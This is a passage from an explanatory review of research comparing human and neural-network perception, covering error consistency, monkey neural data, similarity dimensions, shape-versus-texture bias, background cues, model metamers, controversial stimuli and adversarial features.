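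Eighty images is far below the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend. Only about a dozen of the 34 models that beat human accuracy have a 95% interval entirely above the human average. Athreya and Malladi say the best models match human consistency but do not exceed it, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the ceiling. The ceiling is an average over pairs of people whose kappas ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Noise in the two measures would usually weaken the correlation between them, so the true correlation may be stronger than 0.38. The people also had only a fifth of a second to look at each silhouette.

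Results on one task poorly predicted results on the others, with rank correlations between tasks ranging from 0.15 to 0.62. Among the vision networks, DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, was the most human-like on colours but middling on objects, while CLIP was the most human-like on objects but unremarkable on colours. Anyone claiming that a model "sees like a person" therefore has to specify the task.

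### Comparing networks with monkeys

Marking answers right or wrong discards how close each decision was. Someone sorting pictures into cars and chairs may find one car obvious and hesitate over another, yet get both right. Qian and colleagues use *decision-variable correlation* to compare how strongly two observers lean toward one answer or the other on each image. The measure can use every image, including those that both observers get right.

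Their data came from electrodes in two macaque monkeys that viewed 3,200 images of eight kinds of object, including cars, chairs, faces and fruit. The researchers used 100 neurons per monkey, from two brain areas important for recognising objects. For each pair of categories, they found the weighted combination of neural activity that best separated the two, which gave every image a score, for example from very chair-like to very car-like. They did the same with the activity in each network's next-to-last layer. Then they correlated the monkey's scores with the network's within each category. Combining cars and chairs would have produced a high correlation simply because both the monkey and the network can tell them apart.

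Noise in the recordings lowers such a correlation, so they divided it by a measure of reliability:

corrected correlation = r_AB / √(r_A × r_B)

Here r_AB is the geometric mean of the correlations between the two observers' scores. The reliabilities, r_A and r_B, measure how well scores from one half of each observer's neurons or network units match scores from the other half. If r_AB is 0.3 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the corrected value is about 0.35.

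The corrected correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57. The correlation between monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet averaged 0.29, and it was lower for the networks with higher ImageNet accuracy (r = −0.70). Training on more or richer data didn't raise the average, which was 0.24 for 13 such networks. Training networks to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause errors, didn't raise it either. Nine such networks averaged 0.27.

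Unlike in the 2020 study, the networks were about as similar to one another as the monkeys were. On the same data, Qian and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.22 between the monkeys, 0.23 between networks, and 0.13 between networks and monkeys. So the gap between networks and animals remains when accuracy and bias are handled better, but it is much smaller than it appeared in the 2020 study.

The 0.57 comes from comparing only one pair of monkeys. The monkeys looked at the pictures without sorting them, and the researchers used a formula to derive their "decisions" from neural activity. The negative correlation with accuracy doesn't necessarily contradict Athreya and Malladi's weak positive one, because the two studies used different species, images and measures, and mostly different models. Neither method identifies the cue behind a difference. A network with a correlation of 0.29 might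 be using texture, background, or the same shape information as a monkey but weighted differently.

### What people and networks treat as alike

Similarity judgments can give a better idea of what the difference is. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared the 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices from the THINGS collection with choices from VGG-16, an image classifier that vision scientists often use as a model of human sight. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so the researchers derived its choices from similarities in its internal activity, much as in Avitan and Golan's study. This produced 20 million choices, based on 24,102 photographs of the same 1,854 objects.

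They then looked for a short list of properties that could explain each set of choices. Every object gets a score of zero or more on each dimension, and the similarity of objects i and j is the sum of the products of their scores:

s_ij = Σ_d y_id × y_jd

The higher s_ij is relative to the values for the other two pairs, the more likely the third object is to be the odd one out. A program starts with 150 dimensions and random scores, adjusts the scores to predict the choices, and pushes most of them towards zero. It then drops dimensions on which hardly any object scores much above zero. This left 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16. The dimensions have no names, so researchers have to look at the photographs with the highest scores on each one and judge what they have in common.

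An orange, a banana and a basketball can be scored on two dimensions, "food" and "round". If the orange scores 2 on food and 1 on round, the banana 2 and 0, and the basketball 0 and 1, then the orange has a similarity of 4 to the banana and 1 to the basketball, so the basketball is the likely odd one out. Doubling the "round" scores and halving the "food" scores makes the banana the likely odd one out instead. But with an orange, an apple and a hammer, the hammer is the likely odd one out under both sets of scores, because the apple is also round and a food. Matching answers on these three objects would therefore not reveal the difference in scores.

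Two members of the laboratory, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, rated each dimension as mainly about meaning (such as being food), mainly visual (such as being round or green), a mixture, or unclear. They agreed on 82% of them, and a third rater settled the rest. Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, while far more of VGG-16's were visual or mixed. Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ in content. On the animal dimension, VGG-16 gave very low scores to some animals that scored highly for people, and high scores to some cages and mesh.

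The overall correlation between the human and VGG-16 similarities was 0.55, which does not show whether people and the network relied on the same dimensions. Mahner and colleagues tested which dimensions mattered for individual choices by removing one at a time and recalculating the probability of each choice, for 10 million sets of three photographs. Dimensions of meaning mattered most for people, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered more for VGG-16. In a sizable share of cases, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions.

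Mahner and colleagues tested whether it mattered that people were told to judge the objects while the network processed whole photographs. They asked new participants to judge either the object or the whole image in 300 sets of three, and the instruction made no detectable difference. Four other networks had the same visual bias, although it was smaller in CLIP. The labels are still human judgments about groups of photographs, but a separate check using word meanings learned from text largely supported them.

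VGG-16's choices also depend on how the researchers derived them. They didn't refit its features to human choices, so a network's features could contain plenty of information about meaning that has little effect on its choices.

A follow-up study suggests that many networks do contain such information. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models and measured how often each dimension recurred in the other models. Raters described 80% of the most widely shared dimensions as about meaning, or about both meaning and appearance, but found no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared ones. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions predicted 42% of human odd-one-out choices on average, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. But the less shared dimensions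 contributed about as much as the more shared ones to how each model grouped objects. Many networks may have the dimensions people use, along with others that affect the network's groupings just as much but have little effect on people's judgments.

Models trained on language may be closer to people. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues collected odd-one-out judgments from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision and extracted 66 dimensions from each model's judgments. These dimensions aligned strongly with the human ones. But similar dimensions don't guarantee similar choices. In Athreya and Malladi's test with 500 sets of three objects, the best model, GPT-5.5, made the most common human choice 56% of the time. Always picking the same position would have scored 39%, and the human ceiling was 86%.

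Removing a dimension from these fitted descriptions also differs from removing a property from a picture. Animals share fur, legs and outlines, so a dimension that raters label "animal" could partly reflect how animals look, in people as well as in networks. Mahner and colleagues altered a few photographs, for example by turning a white toilet black, and VGG-16's scores mostly changed as expected from the labels. They did this only for the network, so the labels for the human dimensions rest on the raters' judgment and the check against word meanings.

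## Changing the shape, texture and background of images

Researchers can test whether a network relies on a cue by changing the cue and seeing whether the network's answer changes. Mahner and colleagues did this with a few photographs, but tested only a network. Other researchers have altered hundreds of images and shown them to both people and networks, mostly to find out whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. Their findings have conflicted since 2018, and much of the conflict comes from how they altered the images.

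### Setting shape against texture

A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's outline and the texture of its fur, so the label "cat" doesn't show which of them a convolutional neural network (CNN) used. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the two, starting with silhouettes and line drawings, which keep the shape but have little or no texture. Networks did much worse on these than people did. But the networks had learned from photographs, so they might have failed only because these images look so different from photographs.

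The researchers therefore made *cue-conflict images*, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another and still look somewhat like photographs. For example, a program that transfers the style of one picture to another redrew a cat with the skin of an elephant. Ten people and four networks sorted 1,280 such images into 16 categories. The people's instructions didn't mention shape or texture. The score ignores answers that match neither cue:

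share of shape choices = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. Another ten people, told to ignore the shape and click on the texture, still showed a substantial preference for shape.

Networks may rely on texture because it is enough to do well on ImageNet. A network that looks at images only in patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to contain the shape of a cat, included the right label in its five best guesses for 70% of ordinary test images. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which each photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. This network chose the shape 81% of the time, so the preference for texture was not built into the design. But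 it labelled 60% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 76% for the standard network. Unlike the grass behind a cow, fur is part of the animal, so someone who only wants correct labels might not consider texture a shortcut.

### How much of the image each cue fills

Texture had an advantage in these images. The style program spreads elephant skin over the whole picture, including the background, while the cat's outline takes up only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, painted the background white, leaving texture only on the object. An ordinary ResNet-50's shape choices rose from 21% to 66%. When they halved the object's height and width as well, which left a quarter of the textured area but half the length of the outline, shape choices reached 88%. They also trained smaller networks on simple coloured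 circles, shapes and patterns. These networks preferred whichever features covered the most pixels, and had no general preference for colour, shape or texture once the pixel counts were similar.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, found the same effect with a test modelled on experiments with children. They checked whether a network's internal representation of one image was closer to that of another with the same shape or another with the same texture. As they faded the background to white, ResNet-50's shape choices rose from 2% to slightly more than half, and several other networks reached 70–80%. But untrained ResNet-50 networks also favoured shape in this test, so the score partly reflects something other than what a network has learned about objects.

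The human participants saw the same images, with texture covering the whole picture, and still chose the shape. The size of the textured area alone therefore can't explain why people and networks answered differently. But it does mean that the 22% figure for ResNet-50 depends on the set of images used.

The human figure is also hard to interpret, because people may not have recognised many of the textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shape in some cue-conflict images and the texture in others. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. Someone who can't tell what a texture belongs to will choose the shape or guess, even if they would have chosen the texture had they recognised it.

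The share of shape choices also doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that gets the shape right in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same share as one that gets 80% and 20%. When they let convolutional networks choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the networks gave the shape label for 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture label for 21%, so most answers matched neither. They replaced these images with separate sets that each show only one cue, and scored each network by how high it ranked the right label. On this measure, ResNet-50 used shape and texture about equally. This tests how well each cue works alone rather than which one the network follows when they conflict. The shape images also showed different objects from the texture images, such as clocks in one set and strawberries in the other.

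A network's share of shape choices can rise just because it has become worse at using texture. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues tested for this with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, one set of pieces forms a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it labels both pictures correctly, so it has to use the arrangement. Networks trained on images with altered textures, as in the 2018 experiment, had much higher shares of shape choices than standard networks but did little or no better on these pairs. Much of the rise in shape choices in the 2018 experiment, from 22% to 81%, may therefore have come from weaker use of texture.

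Two networks with similar accuracy on ordinary images scored very differently on the same test. A vision transformer (a newer design that lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly) labelled 76% of ImageNet test images correctly, and a version of SigLIP labelled 75% correctly. On the rearranged pictures, the vision transformer got 24% of pairs right and SigLIP got 78%.

### Removing one cue at a time

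In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened shape, texture and colour one at a time instead of setting cues against each other. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into 9 or 36 squares and shuffled them. To weaken texture, they smoothed away fine detail with a filter that mostly preserves edges. To remove colour, they made grey versions. People chose from an alphabetical list of category names, because the earlier experiment had used icons whose outlines might have steered people towards shape.

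The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and three networks kept. The two ResNet-50 networks have the same design, but the first had basic training and the second used a newer training recipe.

| Observer | 9 shuffled squares | 36 shuffled squares | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
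| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when the researchers weakened texture, and nearly three quarters when they cut images into 36 squares and shuffled them. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relied mainly on local shape, the form of parts such as an ear or a wheel. Cutting an image into 36 small squares breaks up many parts that nine larger squares would leave whole. People also lost the most accuracy with 36 squares, but far less than the network did. The newer training removed much of this difference without changing the network's design, and CLIP was almost indistinguishable from people.

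Only 20 people took part, and the choice of photographs may have affected the result. Apart from a few added by hand, the photographs were those a ResNet-50 had labelled most confidently. They probably contain several strong cues, so a network could lose one and still give the right label. Weakening texture might reduce accuracy more on less obvious photographs. Newer training recipes also often include images with pieces missing, which may have prepared networks trained this way for shuffled squares.

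The features that networks relied on also depended on what they had learned to classify. When trained on medical images, ResNet-50 relied more on colour, which is often important for diagnosis. When trained on aerial and satellite images, it relied more on texture, perhaps because places like fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above.

### Why preference and reliance can differ

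A network can give texture more weight than shape and still recognize objects without texture. Suppose it adds up points for each label and picks the label with the most. A cat's shape adds 2 points for "cat" and its fur adds 3, an elephant's skin adds 3 points for "elephant", and stray details give any other label at most 1. If an image has a cat's shape and an elephant's skin, "elephant" wins by 3 to 2. If an ordinary photograph of a cat has its fur smoothed away, "cat" still wins, with 2 points against at most 1.

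Now suppose the photographs have busier backgrounds, which give some other label 2.5 points. The network still chooses "elephant" in the conflict, but without fur, "cat" now loses with 2 points to the other label's 2.5. The same network now has a different reliance score, because the score depends on how much other evidence the photographs contain. A reliance score therefore describes a network on a particular set of images, just as a preference score does.

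So ResNet-50 could prefer texture in the 2018 images and still keep 80% of its accuracy without much texture in the 2025 ones. The word "texture" also had somewhat different meanings in the two studies. As textures for man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many copies of the same object, such as rows of bottles. A network that relied on local shape could recognise the neck of a bottle in such a picture, and its answer would count as a texture choice in the 2018 score.

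### Matching the damage

The 2025 study can show whether shape or texture matters more only if it altered both equally severely, and it probably didn't. By its own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. Those measures also aren't on a common scale. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that moving a picture sideways by five pixels greatly lowers the shape scores, although people can still recognize the object.

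Jiang and colleagues instead measured how much an alteration blurs the differences between categories. They described every image with a long list of numbers that record patterns of light and dark at several scales in different parts of the picture. From the unaltered images, they worked out which combinations of these numbers best separate the 16 categories. They then calculated

J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories)

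for the unaltered images and for each altered set. J is high when pictures of cats lie close together and far from pictures of cars. Their Semantic Degradation Index is

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_unaltered

If J is 2 for the unaltered images and 1.5 after blurring, the index is 0.25. A fair comparison would use a shape distortion that also scores about 0.25. The researchers blurred images to weaken texture and warped them like a rubber sheet to disrupt shape, each at many strengths. At similar index values, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under warping, which suggests that they relied more on texture.

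The index depends on features that the researchers chose by hand. This avoids using a neural network to measure the damage, which might bring in its own reliance on texture or shape. But equal damage to these features isn't necessarily equal damage to everything that could identify an object. The features record where in the picture each pattern occurs, so warping may change them a great deal even when the object stays easy to recognise. If so, a warp would be less harmful than a blur with the same index, and networks would do better on the warped images whichever cue they relied on. The researchers found broadly similar trends with three other measures of how well categories separate, but changing the measure doesn't correct for a poor choice of features.

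Jiang and colleagues also replaced the smoothing filter with ordinary blur and the shuffling with warping, and these changes, rather than the matching, may have reversed the 2025 result. In their pilot test, which used one strength of each and no matching, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy to blur than to warping. Blur softens outlines as well as texture, so some of that loss may reflect reliance on shape. Together, the two studies show that standard convolutional networks are sensitive to both kinds of damage, but they don't settle which cue these networks rely on more. Only the 2025 study tested people on the altered images, so it is the better evidence for a difference between people and networks. That difference was largest for local shape.

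### Bodies and backgrounds

A background can be a strong cue even though it isn't part of the thing to be recognised. Aglinskas and Anzellotti (2025), in *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks*, tested how well 28 people and several networks recognised 50 human actions in short videos. They made one version of the videos with only the person's body on black, and another with only the background, with the person removed and the gap filled in. They enlarged the gap so its outline wouldn't reveal the person's pose. With five answers to choose from, guessing would be right 20% of the time.

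| Observer | Original video | Body only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 94% | 76% |
| Standard network | 53% | 20% | 40% |
| Network with separate body and background parts | 66% | 63% | 43% |

The background was a useful cue for people too, since they could often guess the action from it alone. But they did even better when they saw only the body, while the standard network's accuracy fell to chance. The researchers suggest that a network learns about backgrounds faster because they fill more of the picture than bodies do.

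But the standard network's training included no bodies on black backgrounds, so it might have failed partly because these images were so unfamiliar. The researchers trained one part of the third observer in the table on bodies alone. Its 63% score shows that a network can recognise many of the actions from the body, but some of its advantage may come from training on black backgrounds. The people may have remembered some of the videos from earlier rounds, because they saw the background-only versions first, then the body-only ones and then the originals.

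Putting a body or object on a real but unsuitable background avoids the unnaturalness of a black one. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them into scenes that had originally contained something else. They ranked each pairing by how similar the pasted object was to the original, according to ten trained classifiers. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the most and least similar pairings, and it fell for all 35 models, including CLIP. On a minority of backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones, accuracy rose instead.

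Models could also get some answers from the background alone. When Bersch and colleagues removed the object, six representative models still chose its exact label from 1,000 options 13% of the time on average. When they kept the object and replaced the scene with black, white or random noise, accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. These models therefore relied mainly on the object but got some help from its surroundings. The researchers didn't test people, who may also find a misplaced object harder to recognise. The steady decline also depends on how the researchers measured similarity, because rankings based on word meanings gave different curves.

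### Models that combine images and language

CLIP resembled people in the 2025 study, possibly because learning from language makes networks use more human-like cues. In line with this, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that vision models trained with help from language relied more on shape and less on texture in cue-conflict images than models trained on images alone.

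Models that can answer questions about pictures fall between the older networks and people in how often they choose shape over texture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) asked a wide range of these models to categorise the 2018 images, and the models chose the shape between 53% and 74% of the time. Changing the wording of the question moved one model's share between 49% and 72% with little effect on its accuracy, so a model's preference on the same images also depends on how the question is worded. But the researchers found it harder to push models towards shape than towards texture. The images also have all the problems that Kim and colleagues found, so the gap between these models and the human figure of 96% is hard to interpret.

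In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used unfamiliar objects, so the test didn't ask which of two known categories an image belonged to. They showed people and five models a picture of an object with a made-up name, then an altered version, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. The alterations changed the object's shape, texture, parts or background in up to 20 steps. Thirty people gave 2,400 ratings.

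People and models were both more willing to accept an object's name after a change of texture than after a change of shape. But the models still accepted the name for altered objects that people rejected. The models and people responded to similar cues but differed in how much change they allowed, which is the reverse of agreeing for different reasons. The images came from an image generator. Tür and colleagues checked 100 of the more complex alterations and found 18 faulty. The models included GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

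Vision-language models differ in how they use backgrounds. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA named 62% of objects correctly in full scenes and 71% when the background was masked. The background helped another model, InternVL. Removing it can therefore take away a useful cue for one model and a distraction for another, and averaging results across models would hide both effects.

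### What altered images add to patterns of errors

Altering images can reveal differences between observers even when they all classify the originals correctly, whereas comparing errors works only if they make some. On the original photographs in Burgert and colleagues' study, people were right 97% of the time and the basic ResNet-50 95%, so those answers could have revealed almost no difference between them. After the researchers divided each photograph into 36 squares and shuffled them, people kept about three quarters of their accuracy and the network little more than a quarter. Altering images can also test a particular cause of errors. If two observers both do badly on dark photographs, their errors don't show whether darkness is the reason, but brightening the photographs would.

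No alteration changes only one cue. Cutting an image into squares and shuffling them breaks up shapes, but it also adds straight edges where the squares meet and mixes parts of the object with the background. Smoothing leaves some texture and weakens some outlines. A black background removes the scene but makes the whole image unlike anything in training. When accuracy falls, the cause could be the loss of the intended cue, damage to another cue, or the image's difference from the training images.

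Researchers can narrow this down by using alterations with different side effects. Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests on networks using a second way to weaken each cue, such as rotating the squares in place instead of shuffling them, and found a similar pattern. When they weakened two cues at once, networks did best with only shape remaining, worse with only texture, and almost failed with only colour. Another useful control would be to draw the edges of the 36 squares on photographs without moving the squares. If accuracy also fell on these photographs, some of the loss after shuffling would come from the added edges rather than the missing shape.

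## Images and sentences designed to make models and people disagree

A researcher can test whether a network relies on texture only after suspecting that it does. A network may also use cues that nobody has thought of, and finding those requires a search that doesn't start from a guess. Several groups have run such searches by computer, using a model's outputs or internal activity to find inputs that the model and people, or two models, respond to differently.

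### Metamers

Two physically different lights can look the same colour because they have the same effect on the eye. Psychologists call such pairs metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A *model metamer* is an image that produces nearly the same activity as a particular photograph at some stage of a network.

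To make a metamer, they recorded the network's activity at that stage for a photograph of, say, a cat. Then they repeatedly adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image to bring its activity closer to the photograph's. In these networks, two images that match at one stage also match at every later stage, so the network gives both the same label. The metamer preserves whatever the rest of the network uses to reach its answer, while everything else about the image can change. If people used the same information, they should still see a cat.

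Feather and colleagues tested whether people could recognise metamers, which are images generated to produce nearly the same activity in a given stage of a network as a photograph does. They tested ten vision networks, with 21 or 22 people sorting the images into 16 categories. People could recognise metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the original photographs, but their accuracy fell to near chance (about 6%) for the last stages, where many of the images looked like noise. Four of the networks had been among the top 11 on a benchmark for predicting brain activity. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave a similar result with sounds.

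Networks trained on photographs with altered textures choose shape much more often in cue-conflict images, but their metamers were just as hard to recognise, so the preference for texture doesn't explain the difficulty.

A metamer may reveal a peculiarity of one network rather than a general difference between networks and people. Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers, and across all the models, people and other networks tended to recognise the same metamers. Training a network to resist adversarial examples made its metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, although people still found the late-stage ones harder than photographs. Individual people may have similar peculiarities, but researchers can't record a brain in enough detail to find out.

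Later work supports this reading. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that late-stage metamers of single networks were still unrecognisable, but that images matched to several networks at once could look natural. The search method also matters. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a different method to find images that a network represents alike. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised metamers, even though the images differed more from the original photographs. The 2023 experiment therefore shows that a network can give the same response to a cat and to something no person would call a cat. It does not show how common such images are among all those that produce the response.

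### Images that divide two models

Metamers are used to compare one network with people, but Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, wanted to find out which of several networks is most like people. In their example, a network tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the photograph. This works because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Such a network could match human labels more often than one that uses the animals' appearance, so a comparison on ordinary photographs would favour the wrong network.

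Their solution was to create *controversial stimuli*, inputs that two models classify differently. For an image that model A should call a 7 and model B a 3, the score is

c = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A(7) is the probability that A gives to the image containing a 7. If these four numbers are 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the score is 0.80. A program starts with noise and changes the pixels to raise the score, and the researchers keep images that reach at least 0.75. Since the models contradict each other, a person's answer has to count against at least one of them.

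Thirty people judged 720 controversial images of digits and 100 ordinary ones, rating how likely each image was to contain each digit. When the program designed an image to make two standard classifiers disagree, the image usually looked meaningless to people, although each classifier confidently identified a digit in it. The model that best predicted the human ratings had learned what each digit looks like and chose the digit most likely to have produced the image. On the ordinary digits, however, the standard classifiers predicted people's ratings better than this model did. In a second experiment, with 60 people and small colour photographs, the best model combined this approach with ordinary classification. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did, so the method ranked the models but did not find one that works as people do.

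The choice of images can affect whether a study tells models apart. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) compared six networks with the same basic design but different training, such as identifying people, classifying objects or reconstructing pictures. In the study, 864 people arranged pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. With randomly chosen computer-generated faces seen from the front, no network predicted the judgments significantly better than any other. With pairs chosen to make the networks disagree, four of the six clearly outperformed the other two.

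### Networks trained to resist small changes

Because adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise, it might also bring a network's categories closer to human ones. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), using four of the most resistant ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator in place of noise so that the images would contain object-like forms. They searched for images that one network would call, for example, a lion and another a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 images.

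Each of the four networks agreed with people on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the images made to divide it from another network. The average had to be 50%, because every answer a person could give matched one of the two networks and contradicted the other. The important result is that none of the four did clearly better than the rest. By comparison, the majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The test could have picked out a human-like network, since in a simulation where "human" answers came from one network's own probabilities, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

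Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the networks' agreement with them stayed between 45% and 55%, so ambiguous images didn't explain the disagreement either.

Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 resistant classifiers that were not used to make the images. On average, these agreed with individual people on 67.3% of images, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. This comparison is more informative, but it still favours people, because the program chose the images to divide networks. The 17 classifiers agreed with one another on only 67.2% of images. If images could be made to divide two particular people, other people might disagree about them more too. All 21 networks choose from a fixed list of labels, so the results may not hold for models such as GPT-5.5 that can discuss a picture.

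### Controversial sentences

*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) compares the probabilities that nine language models gave to sentences with the judgments of 100 English speakers. The speakers were shown pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which sentence they were more likely to encounter. The models ranged from a table of how often pairs of words occur together to GPT-2, a forerunner of today's chat models.

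When the researchers randomly paired sentences from Reddit comments, the models mostly preferred the same sentence in each pair, and none predicted people's choices significantly better than another. Even the table of word pairs did well, though it has no grammar and no memory beyond the previous word. Its agreement with people is therefore little evidence that it judges sentences as they do.

They then searched the comments for pairs on which two models disagreed. One pair was "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him". GPT-2 gave the second sentence the higher probability, while another model, ELECTRA, gave it to the first. All ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust. Vernon Roche is a video game character, so his name may have appeared more often in GPT-2's training text than in what most people read or hear. On pairs like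 these, GPT-2 and RoBERTa predicted people's choices best, and the table of word pairs did worst.

In a third test, a program replaced words in a real sentence so that one model's probability for it fell while another's did not. "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which ELECTRA rated at least as likely as the original. People tended to prefer the real sentences, so every model scored below chance at predicting their choices when it had rated the altered sentence at least as likely. This included GPT-2, although an earlier study had found that its internal activity could predict nearly all the predictable variation in people's brain responses to sentences. That study had fitted GPT-2's activity to the brain data, which can hide differences between the model and the brain for the reasons that Avitan and Golan found in vision networks.

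These models are old, and most tests of newer ones have been easier. *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025) compared models including Llama-3, Mistral and OLMo with 126 people on 500 pairs of sentences that differed in phrase order. GPT-2 and OLMo matched people best, and versions trained to follow instructions often did worse than the models they came from. The pairs were not chosen to make the models disagree with each other, so a good match is weak evidence that models and people share the same reasons. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reports that probabilities from eight newer models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, can also fail on hand-edited sentences.

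### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the tiny changes in adversarial examples, which can look like meaningless noise, often contain a real cue.

They call a feature useful if it goes with the correct label on average, and robust if it still does after the worst small change an attacker could make. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) measure some feature of image x. Then f is

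useful if E[y · f(x)] > 0

robust if E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0

where E is the average over images and the minimum covers every change δ that is small enough to be allowed. Suppose the first average is 0.8 for ear shape and 0.2 for a faint pattern in the pixels, and an attacker can lower either by 0.3. Ear shape still points to the right animal, at 0.5, but the pattern now points to the wrong one, at −0.1. Ordinary training has no reason to avoid the pattern, because it improves accuracy as long as nobody interferes.

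To find out whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered every photograph in a collection so that a standard network would misclassify it, for example classifying a dog as a cat. They labelled each altered photograph with the network's wrong answer, so the new training set looked mislabelled to people. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and on a reduced version of ImageNet.

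| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, same new label for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fresh network got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, so ordinary photographs of cats must contain something like the pattern added for "cat", and contain it more than photographs of other things do. If the tiny changes had been noise that set off a fault in the first network, the fresh network could still have learned them, because in its training set the noise for "cat" always came with the label "cat". But ordinary photographs of cats wouldn't contain that noise, so the network would have had to guess in the test and would have got about 10% right.

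The last row of the table shows that any visible clues to the new labels in the altered photographs can't explain the fresh network's success. In that experiment, every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "frog". A network that learned only from visible features would then call real dogs cats and real cats frogs, and get everything wrong. The fresh network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned the faint patterns even though the visible features also predicted its training labels.

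The fresh network's success shows that the patterns are useful cues. The original network changed its answers when the researchers changed the patterns, so the patterns were also among the reasons for its answers. Neither result shows where the patterns come from. They could be part of how cats look, or side effects of how people photographed cats and stored the pictures. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues that deep learning needs a theory of such artifacts.

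Some adversarial examples contain no useful cue. Ilyas and colleagues cite another researcher who built adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls this kind "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular trained network. A network's sensitivity to a tiny change therefore does not by itself show that it uses a predictive pattern. Something like the retraining experiment is needed to distinguish such a pattern from a bug.

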